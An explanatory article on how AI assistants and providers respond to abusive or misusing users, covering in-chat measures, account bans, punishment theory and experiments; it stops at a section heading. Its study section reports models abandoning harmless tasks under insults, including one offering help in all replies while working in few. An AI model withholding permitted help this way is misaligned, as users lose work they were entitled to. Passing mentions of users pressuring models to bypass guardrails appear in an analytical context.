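# How AI services refuse, end or withdraw service from abusive users

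## What it means for an AI service to withdraw from a user

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation with a user. Withdrawal of service means any step by which an assistant or its provider, the company that runs it and sets its terms, stops or reduces help because of the user's conduct. Some users repeatedly insult or harass the assistant, while others try to use it to hurt people or to do things the provider's rules forbid. The assistant may then stop helping inside the conversation, and the provider may restrict, suspend or close the user's account. Shops and bars also turn some customers away, but AI is unusual because the product itself can do this.

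### One conversation, from a warning to a ban

People tend to call everything an AI assistant might do after a user turns abusive "refusing", but the possible replies leave the user in very different positions. For this reason, *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example close to the following. A user asks an assistant to find the fault in a short, harmless program that crashes whenever it opens an empty file. The first two fixes fail, and a few messages later the user is writing mostly insults, though the messages still include the error report.

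The mildest response to an abusive user is to set a limit on how they speak to the assistant. For example, the assistant says that it will help but will not engage with insults, and then supplies the corrected line of code. Guey and colleagues call this boundary setting. On its own, it does not withdraw any service, since the user still gets the fix.

A pause goes further, because the assistant stops work on the bug and writes that it can help when the user is ready. This is soft withdrawal, in which the assistant steps back in its reply but leaves the user a way to resume. Guey and colleagues also class a reply as soft if it ends the current exchange but offers help later or in a new thread. They usefully distinguish offering help from giving it, since an assistant can end every reply with an invitation to continue without ever working on the code.

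Refusal, in the strict sense, means declining one request while remaining available for others. Suppose the user, during a tirade, demands a threatening email to the colleague who wrote the original program. The assistant can decline to write the email and keep working on the bug.

Hard disengagement is an unconditional statement that the assistant will not continue, with no route to resume. Guey and colleagues give the example "I will leave the conversation here." They point out that such a reply does not establish that the application ended the session. The message box may well still work, and a user who types into it may get another answer.

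Conversation ending is a product function that closes a chat, which an AI can't do just by saying the chat is over. Anthropic announced this function for its assistant, Claude, in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025). The user can't send any more messages in the closed chat but can open a new one immediately. A bar at the bottom of the screen reads "Chat ended by Claude" and has a button for starting again.

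The measures described so far apply within one conversation. The remaining ones apply to the user's account, so they carry over from chat to chat. The lightest restricts a feature or a capacity. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes filters that can block a reply when detection software flags the content as harmful. The company may apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, and it lifts the stricter filters after a period with few or no violations. These users can still log in and debug code, but some prompts that used to go through no longer do. Stricter filters would be an odd remedy for a user whose only offence is rudeness, because they are meant to detect harmful content and the code contains none. A cap on the number of messages would fit the case better.

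A suspension blocks access to the whole account temporarily, and a ban blocks it permanently. While locked out, the debugging user cannot ask about the crash or anything else. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which lists prohibited uses of its products, also bars banned users from returning through a new account or someone else's.

A user who swears at a chatbot over a bug would probably not lose access. Shanklin's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a rule against such treatment of its models in October 2026. The rule took effect on 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company means it for extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", and exempts common frustration, dark creative themes and model testing. Anger at a failed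 fix looks like common frustration. It is less clear how the rule applies to a user who, forty insults later, still wants the code repaired but whose insults are no longer about the code. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* noted that the company had published no comprehensive definition of abusive behaviour.

TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* reports that closing the chat remains the "primary enforcement mechanism" and that nobody outside the company knows whether it will also ban people for abuse. The policy would allow a ban, because it now lists cruelty to models as a violation, and Anthropic reserves the right to warn a user or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access over any suspected violation.

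### Abuse of the model and misuse

The debugging user is abusing the model, because the insults, cruelty or harassment are aimed at the AI itself, whatever the task. Misuse means using the AI to harm others or to do what the provider's rules forbid. A second user who is polite throughout but asks for a program that will encrypt a hospital's files and display a ransom demand is misusing the AI without abusing it, and all the danger falls on people outside the conversation.

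An AI service may close a chat with a user who is abusive or with one who keeps making harmful requests, but the reasons for closing the two chats have little in common. Anthropic built its function for ending chats to handle "persistently harmful or abusive" interactions, a phrase that covers both users. Its examples of harmful requests include attempts to get information that would enable large-scale violence.

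Anthropic's main reason for closing the chat with the debugging user is the model's possible welfare, since a system like Claude might have interests of its own that an exchange could harm. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" but treats the question as serious enough to warrant caution. With the ransomware user, the obvious reason is to protect the hospital. Refusing the request already withholds the program, and closing the chat also stops the user from rewording the request in that chat to get round the refusal.

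Cost could justify ending either conversation, since every reply uses computing time, but a provider that charges by use has little reason to worry about this. The law is mostly relevant to misuse, because insulting software is generally not a crime. Anthropic's policy forbids many things that are crimes in most countries, and the company has committed to reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities when it detects it.

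How far a measure needs to go depends on its purpose. If the aim is to spare the model an abusive exchange, ending the exchange mostly achieves it, and there is no need to refuse the same person's polite question the next morning. Closing a chat does little to protect a third party, such as a hospital, because the user can open another chat within seconds and try a different story. Providers therefore have more reason to act against the account, and sometimes to contact the police, when they are protecting third parties than when they are only protecting the model.

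The reasons can also fail separately. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the idea of model welfare. CBS News reported his argument that Anthropic is in effect training Claude to think it may be conscious, and that a powerful system with that belief may be impossible to control. If he is right, the main argument for closing the debugging user's chat fails, but the argument for closing the ransomware user's chat is unaffected.

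Another argument for withdrawing from abusive users does not depend on AI welfare. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI agent's engagement should depend on appropriate behaviour by the user. It bases this on the interests of users and society, so someone who is certain that Claude feels nothing could accept it.

A user can abuse a model and misuse it in the same conversation. For example, a user may keep insulting and threatening a model to get it to write ransomware that it first refused to write. The abuse is then a means of misuse, and Anthropic's policy covers it under a different heading, which forbids users to bypass the product's guardrails by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs.

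### Who decides, and on what information

Inside the chat, the model decides, at least in the sense that it generates the replies that set a limit on tone, pause, refuse or close the chat. Training and the provider's instructions shape what it does, and it relies mainly on the text of the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude can lack persistent memory and that current models can behave harmfully through limited understanding of context. The model will usually have no record that the debugging user did the same thing in six other chats this week. It also cannot check whether the user is a researcher testing how chatbots respond to insults.

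An automated classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic's detection models work this way, and a flag from one of them can stop a reply from reaching the user. A classifier responds to patterns in the content and has no information about the user's motives beyond the text itself. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters sometimes flag innocent content and miss harmful content. It therefore tells users in its usage policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. The company places a user under the stricter filter only if the account has a history of violations, so one flagged message is not enough.

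A provider's human reviewers, who at Anthropic belong to the Safeguards Team, can in principle compare a user's chats, look up earlier warnings, and read the user's appeal. The standard they apply need not be high. Anthropic's usage policy allows action when the company suspects that a user *may* have broken the rules, whereas *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), its public summary of enforcement, describes cases where the company learns that a user *has* broken them. A provider can also automate a suspension entirely, so a ban notice does not prove that a person read the conversation.

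Courts get involved last, if at all. A judge sees the logs, the contract, the testimony and whatever else the parties put in evidence, including what happened offline and whether anybody got hurt. The judge therefore has much more information than the model had, but gets it months or years later. A court can also order a provider to restore an account, pay damages or cut somebody off against the provider's wishes.

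The people or systems with the least information generally control the measures that affect the user least. If a model misjudges the debugging user's mood, that user loses one chat. The arrangement fails when a severe measure is based on little information, as when software closes an account because of a few flagged messages.

Many people also use a model through another company's product, such as a coding tool. Anthropic applies its usage policy to both the developers of these products and their customers. Someone debugging code with such a tool might therefore lose their account with the toolmaker without ever having dealt with Anthropic.

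### Losing access for reasons other than conduct

An AI service withdraws from a user when it cuts off access because of the user's conduct. Users can also lose access because of their status, for example when a subscription lapses, when they move to a country where the provider does not offer the product, or when the provider finds that they are too young. The locked screen may look much like the one a banned user sees, and Anthropic's *Safeguards*, a collection of help pages, lists identity verification and age assurance alongside warnings and appeals. But losing access because of status involves no accusation, and the user can regain access if that status changes. A user who loses access for conduct is accused of wrongdoing, and has to dispute the facts or promise to behave differently to get it back.

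Access to single features can also depend on a user's status. Anthropic's safeguards block some requests in computer security, where the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders. Security professionals can apply for adjusted access through a verification programme, but those who have not applied may be blocked in the same way as attackers.

The distinction between status and conduct is less clear when people work around a status rule. Letting a subscription run out is a matter of status, but paying with a stolen card is conduct, and Anthropic lists it under abuse of its platform. Living in an unsupported country is hardly misconduct, yet the policy treats using the service from one as a violation in itself. Anthropic's enforcement summary also names its supported-regions policy among the rules whose breach can lead to action against an account. A provider's total of banned accounts may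 therefore include both people who wrote ransomware and people who logged in from an unsupported country.

### The two disputes over withdrawal

One dispute is whether withdrawing service also punishes the user. Ending an abusive exchange is withdrawal, but taking away more than that exchange goes further. A pause deprives the debugging user only of the help that the insults were interrupting, and the user can get it back. A ban over the same quarrel about one bug deprives the user of help with everything, and perhaps of years of saved conversations. The purpose of the measure matters too. Lange and colleagues list "discouraging" among their design strategies, alongside distancing and disengaging, and a measure meant to discourage aims to change the user's future behaviour, as deterrent punishments do.

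The other dispute is whether a provider may withdraw at all. Providers argue that their contracts allow it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are an agreement between the user and the company, and they incorporate the usage policy, so a user who breaks the policy also breaks the agreement. That argument is sound but limited, because the law has not always let a business choose its customers by contract. Railways and telephone companies are the classic common carriers, businesses that must by law serve everyone on reasonable and equal terms, and some people would put AI providers in the same class. Others hold that a provider must cut off a user it has reason to think dangerous. A provider can face both demands over a single account, from the user who wants it back and from the person that user threatened.

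## What separates withdrawing service from punishing a user

A user whose chat closes after forty insults might well feel punished. Whether they have been punished depends on what punishment is, which philosophers and judges have long argued about. The definition matters to them partly because a state owes people safeguards, such as a trial, before it punishes them, but doesn't owe the same safeguards to people it only taxes or regulates.

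### The elements of punishment

*What is punishment?* (Thomsen, 2022) sets out and tests the usual starting point, a definition by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In Hart's standard case, punishment involves pain or other consequences people normally consider unpleasant. It responds to an offence against legal rules and falls on the actual or supposed offender. Other human beings impose it intentionally, acting as an authority under the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

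Hart's definition describes only the standard case, in which a legal authority punishes someone for breaking the law. An AI provider can't punish anyone in that sense, but people also talk about parents, teachers and employers punishing. Radzik, in *Defining Social Punishment*, calls these cases formal social punishment, because the punisher has a defined role in a hierarchy. A provider that enforces its own rules on its own users fits this description fairly well. Radzik adapts a definition from the philosopher David Boonin, on which punishment is "authorized, intentional, reprobative, reactive harming", meaning that someone with the authority to do so deliberately harms a person for breaking a rule, and the harm expresses disapproval.

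An account ban easily meets some of these conditions. It responds to a breach of the rules, the contract gives the provider authority to impose it, and most users would rather keep their accounts. The conditions of intention and disapproval are harder to establish.

Withdrawing service differs from punishing a user mainly in whether the provider wants the user to be worse off. Every ban is deliberate, since somebody chose to block the account or to let software do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* uses taxes to explain the distinction. A government knows that taxes are a burden, but would prefer to pay for roads without burdening anyone. A prison sentence, however, is meant to be a burden and would fail if it weren't. Suppose the provider could reliably stop the user from the previous section from getting ransomware while helping with everything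 else, at no extra cost. If the provider would happily do that instead of banning the user, the inconvenience of a ban is a side effect. If it would feel that the user deserved something worse, the ban is at least partly a punishment.

Thomsen gives a harsher example of a side effect. A group of partygoers ignore the biohazard signs at an abandoned research facility and expose themselves to a dangerous pathogen. The government quarantines them in a former maximum-security prison because no other building is suitable. It is treating them harshly in response to something they did wrong, but many of us would hesitate to call this punishment, since the government only wants to protect everyone else.

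Deterrence is harder to classify. A provider might ban one user to prevent harm by making others take its rules seriously. But the ban only works as a warning if losing an account hurts, so the provider intends the burden as a means, which makes the ban a punishment under most definitions. A pause in the chat also gives the user a reason to stop the insults, but it would still serve part of its purpose if the user didn't mind, because it stops the abusive exchange.

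The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment also expresses condemnation. Parking tickets, demotions and failing grades are unpleasant, but Feinberg called them "nonpunitive penalties" because they carry no condemnation. In a passage quoted in *Punishment as Language*, he describes punishment proper as a conventional way of expressing resentment, indignation and disapproval. On this view, two suspensions of the same length can differ in kind. A suspension is close to a parking ticket if the notice states that the account broke a particular rule and will reopen on Monday, but closer to punishment if the notice calls the user a disgrace.

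According to *The Expressive Theory*, a set of Pomona College course notes, Feinberg also used this idea to expose disguised punishments, which escape the usual legal limits because officials call them something else. The test has a weakness, though, because a punishment can easily be worded politely. Thomsen imagines a hostile AI that rules the world and gives electric shocks to anyone who breaks its rules. Everybody knows it has no moral views, so the shocks condemn no one. If we still want to say that the AI punishes people, then a provider can't show that a ban is merely administrative just by pointing to the neutral tone of its email.

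Withdrawing from someone can itself be a punishment. Thomsen describes a child who feels unfairly treated and refuses to speak to a parent for a week, and Radzik notes that people often punish wrongdoers by pointedly avoiding them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill tried to distinguish avoidance from punishment. He thought we may avoid a person whose character we dislike, "though not to parade the avoidance". In his view, the person may suffer badly from this, but as a natural consequence of their own faults and not because anyone set out to hurt them.

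Mill applied this only to faults that mainly concern the person who has them, and he thought people who injure others could deserve real punishment. If an AI model has no interests, insulting it in private is close to the first kind of fault, and Mill's argument supports stepping away from the user but nothing harsher. If the model can be harmed, the insults look more like an injury to someone else. The ransomware user threatens other people in either case. But Mill was writing about punishment by the law and by public opinion, so his argument doesn't establish that a software company should punish users.

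### How American courts draw the line

American courts face a version of this problem when the government describes a measure as regulation and the person on the receiving end describes it as punishment. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), the measure was the automatic loss of citizenship for Americans who left the country, or stayed away, to avoid the draft. The Court listed seven factors for deciding such cases:

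- whether the measure disables or restrains the person
- whether people have historically regarded it as punishment
- whether it applies only to those who knew they were doing wrong
- whether it promotes retribution and deterrence
- whether the conduct is already a crime
- whether the measure could rationally serve some other purpose
- whether it seems excessive for that other purpose.

The Court warned that these factors often conflict. It thought they favoured calling this measure punitive, but it relied mainly on the history of the law. When Congress debated an earlier version in 1865, both supporters and opponents called the loss of citizenship a penalty. The Court therefore held that the government could not impose it without a criminal trial.

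The factors are a test for laws, so a user can't invoke them against a company's ban, but several of them are still useful for judging one. The Court observed that states have used banishment and exile as punishments throughout history, and an account ban resembles banishment more than prison, though it is much less serious. The factor about excess is probably the most useful, because outsiders can check it. For example, a company would struggle to explain a permanent ban from every product as a way to spare a model one rude conversation.

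The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). It held that Kansas was not punishing people when it confined those it judged dangerous because of a mental abnormality, even though the confinement could continue indefinitely. The state used past conduct only as evidence of danger, not to assign blame. It also had to release people once they were no longer dangerous, and no single proceeding could authorise more than a year of confinement.

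So a measure can be extremely harsh without being a punishment, at least in law. Hart warned against trying to win moral arguments by definition, and a provider that shows its ban is not a punishment still has to show that the ban is fair.

### The difference in numbers

A simple game illustrates the difference between withdrawing and punishing. In each round, two players each choose whether to help the other. Helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 3. Each player gains 2 points if both help, and gets 0 if they have no dealings.

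Suppose one player helps and the other, the defector, gives nothing back. The defector gains 3 and the helper loses 1. In the next round, the helper can help again, stop helping, or give up 1 to take 4 away from the defector. If the defector still gives nothing, the results of that round are as follows.

| Helper's choice | Helper gets | Defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| Help again | −1 | 3 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 |
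| Pay to punish | −1 | −4 |

Withdrawal leaves the defector 3 points worse off than getting more help would, so the defector has a reason to regret losing it. But withdrawal only returns the defector to where they would be if the two had never met. Punishment leaves the defector 4 points below that.

Withdrawal also saves the helper money, while punishment costs money. A helper who cared only about this round would therefore withdraw, and would need another reason to punish, such as hoping the defector will behave better later. Over the two rounds, the defector keeps the 3 from the first round if the helper withdraws, but ends up at −1 if the helper punishes. Someone who thinks wrongdoers should not profit may therefore find withdrawal too lenient.

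For an AI service, closing a chat is normally like the 0 in the table. Fining an abusive user, or deleting their saved work to teach them a lesson, would be more like the −4.

### What happens when people can punish or leave

Researchers who study cooperation often use words like "punish" and "sanction" loosely. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) describe players as punishing a greedy partner when the players only refused to cooperate fully. Arai et al. (2022) count both leaving a partner and withdrawing cooperation as sanctions. It is therefore important to check what the players in each experiment could do.

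For *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues recruited 104 people from colleges around Boston to play in anonymous pairs. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner; otherwise, players moved on to new partners. In the control games, players could only cooperate or defect. In the other games, they could also pay 1 to take 4 from their partner, the option in the last row of the table. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 2 or 3, depending on the version. Defecting was a little harsher than withdrawal, because it took 1 from the partner and gave it to the player, but if both players defected, each ended the round on 0.

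The option to punish raised cooperation from 21.2% to 52.4% of decisions in the version with the smaller benefit, and from 43.0% to 59.7% in the other. But average earnings did not change significantly, because punishing reduces both players' earnings. The players who punished most also tended to earn least, and in the first version none of the top five earners ever punished. To check whether the top earners had just met more cooperative partners, Dreber and colleagues looked at what people did right after a partner defected. High earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish.

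*When Punishment Pays* (2013) argues that this result follows from the set-up, in which there were only two players and punishing took the place of cooperating. In a larger group, a person who stops contributing hurts everyone, whereas punishment can target the freeloader. This is a good reason not to conclude that punishment is never worthwhile. However, an AI provider can stop serving one user without affecting the others, so two-player games are the better comparison here.

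A provider is also much more powerful than most of its users, while Dreber's players were equals. Bone, Wallace and colleagues paired strong players with weak ones in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2015). Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well brought no extra benefit, and in some circumstances made them more likely to keep defecting and to retaliate.

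Games that let players leave have had better results. In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, groups of 24 people played a repeated game of this kind and could cut links to partners or propose new ones. This raised cooperation and, unlike punishment in Dreber's games, also raised average earnings. Cooperators increasingly played with each other.

Either side can leave a relationship, so a person who expects punishment can avoid it by leaving. A banned user, for example, can go to a competitor. *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) describes computer simulations in which the option to leave made it harder for partners to discipline each other, but also let them get away from those who did not cooperate. On balance, cooperation was substantially higher. These results may not apply to a closed chat, because uncooperative players in these games lose something when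 a good partner drops them, while an abusive user can just start a new chat. Closing the old one therefore probably does little to improve that user's behavior.

*To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) looked at why people punish a partner and why they leave one. In each pair of players, one person divided $4 by rolling one of two dice. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of giving that person all the money, and the fair die had a two-thirds chance of an even split. A roller could therefore choose the fair die and still leave the partner with nothing through bad luck. Some partners could then add up to $2 to the roller's earnings or subtract up to $2, while others could stay with the roller or switch to a new one.

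Of the 31 people who could switch, 24 took account of which die the roller had chosen and eight took account of how it landed. Among the 31 who could add or subtract money, 14 responded to the choice and 14 to the result. The experiment was small, and subtracting money was free, which real punishment seldom is. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that people leave because of what a partner will probably do next, and punish partly because of how things turned out. Suppose two users send a model the same dangerous request, and the provider bans only the one whose request newspapers report. Unless the publicity revealed something new about the risk, that ban looks more like punishment than prevention.

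### When "no dealings" is the wrong baseline

In the game, withdrawal is harmless by one standard because it leaves the defector no worse off than a stranger, but real users are often not in a stranger's position.

In the simplest case, a user pays 2 in advance for help worth 3, and the provider withdraws before giving any. This leaves the user down 2. A refund brings them back to 0, but if the provider keeps the money, the effect on the user is the same as a fine of 2, even though the contract may well allow it.

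Withdrawing service can also leave a user who depends on it worse off than if they had never dealt with the provider. If a small business gave up an older tool and rebuilt its customer support around an AI model, a sudden ban would leave it with neither until it could rebuild. Notice and time to move its data would reduce the loss.

A user who has no substitute for the service may lose a lot when it is withdrawn, but withdrawal still returns them to 0, because without the provider they would have had nothing. Anyone who argues that "no dealings" is the wrong baseline has to claim that the user was entitled to the service in the first place. The law assumes such an entitlement when it places some businesses under a duty to serve. If the user has that right, the proper comparison is with other customers, who are still getting help, and cutting the user off takes away something they were owed.

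A user can fall below the right baseline without being punished, as the partygoers in quarantine did. The baseline measures the harm to the user, which is separate from the provider's reasons.

Exclusion can also hurt people who lose nothing material by it. In *How low can you go?* (2004), Zadro, Williams and Richardson studied this with Cyberball, an online game in which players toss a ball to each other and then leave the participant out. Earlier work had found that short periods of this lowered people's ratings on four needs (belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence), even when the other players were strangers they would never see or meet. The researchers tried to make the exclusion too trivial to hurt by convincing participants that they were playing against a computer, but the negative impact was comparable. Participants are unlikely to have thought that the computer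 disliked them, so the result is good evidence that exclusion can hurt even when nobody seems to intend it.

Another experiment used text messages, which are closer to a chat with an AI. PsyPost reports that Smith and Williams had participants exchange texts with two other people, who in one condition sent no replies for eight minutes. The ignored participants reported lower levels of the same four needs. But they had done nothing to deserve the silence, and someone who has just sent dozens of insults and can read why the chat closed may react differently. A user's hurt feelings do not prove that closing the chat was a punishment, but a provider should not assume that closing it is painless because no harm was intended.

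### Six questions to ask of any withdrawal

If intention is mostly what separates punishment from withdrawal, outsiders will have trouble telling them apart. Thomsen points out that we can't directly observe other people's intentions, and that people are often wrong about their own motives. A company's intentions are even harder to judge, because the engineer who wrote the rule for automatic bans and the reviewer who upheld a ban may have had different aims, and perhaps nobody thought about this particular user at all. A practical check therefore has to include things that outsiders can observe, as the following six questions do.

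1. Aim: does the provider want to prevent further harm, or to pay the user back for past conduct? Deterrence belongs with payback here, to the extent that it relies on the loss being painful.
2. Baseline: does the measure leave the user worse off than if they had never dealt with the provider? Prepayment and dependence both count, and so does any right to be served.
3. Scope: does the measure reach no wider than the conduct that prompted it? If blocking one feature would remove the danger, closing the whole account needs another explanation.
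4. Duration: does the user have a way back once the reason for the measure has gone? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about prison sentences that serve only to keep dangerous people away from others, which should last as long as the threat does.
5. Message: does the provider give the user a reason, or a condemnation? "You asked for ransomware" is a reason, even if it is unwelcome.
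6. Side losses: does the user also lose data, money or access to other services? Some bans spread to a company's other products, and a shared account may take colleagues down with it.

Like the Supreme Court's factors, the answers to these questions can conflict, and counting them would be a poor way to decide whether a measure is punishment. Aim matters most because it comes closest to what punishment is, and scope, duration and message are largely evidence of aim. A permanent ban on someone who keeps trying to build ransomware may seem punitive because of its length, but it may still be purely preventive if the provider cannot reliably tell when the danger has passed. A one-day suspension with a long lecture about decency could be more punitive, although it does far less damage.

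The losses a ban causes beyond the service itself are often the best evidence of whether it is meant to punish, because a provider can usually avoid them without giving up any protection. It can refund a banned user's unused credit and let them download old conversations, at least those that contain nothing dangerous, while still refusing new prompts. If it could easily do this and chooses not to, the need to prevent abuse does not explain the extra loss.

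## How assistants respond to abuse within a conversation

An assistant may withdraw some help in its reply to an abusive user before the provider takes any action on the user's account. To measure how often this happens, Guey and colleagues sent the same series of increasingly hostile messages to eight AI models in July 2026 and sorted the replies by how far each model withdrew.

### Eight models under rising abuse

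Each conversation contained five user messages. The first was a neutral request for help with a harmless task. The next four kept the same task but moved from frustration to an insult, then personal abuse and finally sustained abuse. Guey and colleagues wrote eight such series, two each for coding, factual questions, planning and writing. They ran every series three times in English and three times in Chinese, which gave 48 conversations per model.

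Three other AI models then judged each reply alongside the message it answered, with no label showing which model wrote it. The majority verdict decided whether the reply counted as hard disengagement (leaving with no way back), soft withdrawal (stepping back in some other way) or boundary setting (responding to the user's tone). Two more measures were continued availability, where the reply explicitly offered or invited further help, and task-related work, where it contained actual code, editing, explanation, planning or facts, correct or not.

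A reply cannot count as both hard disengagement and soft withdrawal, but soft withdrawal can occur with boundary setting, availability or task work. The table shows how many of each model's 48 replies to the fifth message met each definition.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Available | Task work | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
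| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro announced an unconditional end to the conversation in half of its final replies, while four models never did. Guey and colleagues shuffled the model names among matching conversations 100,000 times to check whether chance could explain the differences, and no shuffle produced differences as large as the real ones. A model's developer is a poor guide to whether it will announce that it is leaving. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did, while its GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15 conversations.

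Hard disengagement appeared in none of the replies to the first three messages, four of the 384 replies to the fourth, and 62 of the 384 replies to the fifth. Language made little difference overall, with 30 of those 62 cases in English and 32 in Chinese.

Guey and colleagues also ran 64 conversations in which the user stayed frustrated throughout but never insulted the assistant. Only one ended in hard disengagement, compared with 11 of the 96 abusive conversations on the same tasks. This suggests that the models were responding to the abuse and not merely to a long, unhappy conversation. But the two sets of messages also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that abuse was the cause.

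The figures for hard disengagement are more reliable than those for soft withdrawal. Human coders labelled a large sample of the replies from six of the models. Agreement between their labels and the automated ones was 0.84 for hard disengagement but only 0.64 to 0.68 for soft withdrawal, where 1 is perfect agreement. "I will not continue" is easy to recognise, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a short, cool reply counts as withdrawal. Some soft withdrawals also include work on the task. At least ten of Grok 4.5's 14 must have done so, or the totals in its row would exceed 48.

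Guey and colleagues call their final analysis exploratory because they settled on it after seeing the results. They also used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a company normally gives a model before a conversation starts. A customer-service bot told to stay calm and finish the job might behave quite differently from the same model without those instructions.

### Why an offer of help is not help

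Claude Fable 5 offered further help in all 48 of its final replies but did any of the work in only seven. Grok 4.5 also offered further help in all 48, and it continued the task in 44. Scoring the models only on whether they remained willing to help would give both a perfect score and hide this difference, which matters to a user whose program still crashes.

In Fable 5's defence, an earlier reply may already have contained the answer by the fifth message, and the judges saw only the last message and the reply to it. Repeating a correct fix to someone who is shouting may also achieve little. But Grok 4.5 received the same messages and nearly always found something to add. In at least 32 of its replies it also objected to the user's tone, so a model can add help and object in the same reply.

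The conversations ended after five messages, at the height of the abuse, so they don't show what Fable 5 would have done if the user had calmed down and accepted its offer to resume. Its pauses would have delayed the user very little if it had returned to work at once, but "available" would overstate its willingness to help if it had kept asking for reassurance. Adding one polite message to the experiment could settle this with little extra work.

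Conversely, an assistant that announces it is leaving may still engage with the user's next message, because the chat stays open. In four conversations, the model answered the fourth message with a hard disengagement, and Guey and colleagues sent the fifth message anyway. Only one of the four replies was another hard disengagement. Four cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that a user who ignores the announcement may well get a different answer.

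### Asking models whether they would continue

Guey and colleagues inferred withdrawal from replies, but Rost, Figlia and Wallraff (2025) asked models directly whether they would continue. For *Stated Preference for Interaction and Continued Engagement (SPICE)*, they wrote 30 short exchanges between a user and an assistant. The user was friendly in ten, abusive in ten and ambiguous in ten. They presented each exchange in four ways to each of four small models that anyone can download, for 480 trials in total. In each trial, the model answered yes or no to whether it would like to interact again with this user behaving the same way.

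The models answered yes in 97.5% of the friendly trials, 60.4% of the unclear ones and 17.9% of the abusive ones. They differed most in the abusive trials, where Gemma 2 never answered yes and Llama 3.1 did so in 17 of 40.

Rost and colleagues argue that the question measures something other than whether a model recognises abuse. In 21 of the abusive trials, the model said that the user was not being abusive, yet in 17 of those it still declined to continue. Their argument is fair, but the answers may not express a preference about the user either. The models almost never rated the assistant's own answer as adequate in the abusive exchanges, even though the user in one published example insults a correct translation. A "no" to continuing might therefore mean only that the exchange seemed to have gone badly.

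The wording of the prompt also had a large effect on the unclear exchanges. When the model received the exchange as a single block of text, an introductory statement that it was taking part in a study reduced the share of yes answers from 87.5% to 27.8%. When it received the same exchange as a normal chat, the statement made almost no difference. The gap between friendly and abusive users remained in every version, so tone clearly affects what these models say. But small models' stated reluctance about someone else's transcript is weak evidence that a model in a real conversation would stop helping.

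### How often users mistreat models, and what comes before

These experiments use scripted abuse, so they can't show how common abuse is. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) looked for it in 777,453 real English conversations from 2023, most of them from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Their first detector searched for phrases typical of insults, threats and attempts to override the model's rules, and their second used labels from OpenAI's software for spotting harmful content.

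At least one detector flagged about 5% of user messages, but many of the flagged messages weren't abuse of the assistant. For example, the harmful-content labels often flagged requests for racist jokes, which ask for toxic text but don't attack the assistant. After correcting a narrower set of flags for such errors, Zeng and colleagues estimated that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of their messages.

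That figure includes attempts to get round the rules and pressure for sexual content, so it is not quite a rate of abuse of the model. It may also be too low, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add cases that both detectors missed. A human reader checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four that one of them should have flagged. People who visit a website to test chatbots probably also behave differently from people who use chatbots at work.

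Attempts to override the rules were most common in the first message, which suggests that users had prepared them beforehand. Insults and threats became more common as conversations went on, rising from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages in conversations with at least twelve user messages. The debugging user, who becomes abusive after two failed fixes, fits this pattern.

Zeng and colleagues also looked at what the assistant had written just before a hostile message. Hostility followed 3.16% of replies that contained an apology and 1.66% of those that didn't. With controls for features such as the reply's length and place in the conversation, the odds of hostility were 1.56 times as high after an apology and 1.97 times as high after a refusal. Much of this association reflects users who were already hostile and stayed that way. Accounting for this lowered the figures to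 1.25 and 1.72.

Apologies may annoy people because they often come instead of a solution. In the sample that Zeng and colleagues checked, more than half of the real apologies offered only deflection. But hard problems could also produce both more apologies and more anger, without either causing the other. Models that apologised more also received less hostility overall, which would be odd if apologies were a major cause. Most of the difference in hostility between models was already present in the first user message, before the model had written anything, so some models seem to attract more hostile users.

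If refusals provoke some users, a pause meant to stop the insults might lead to more of them. Nobody has tested this by randomly assigning abusive users to receive either a pause or a corrected answer.

### Whether rude users get worse answers

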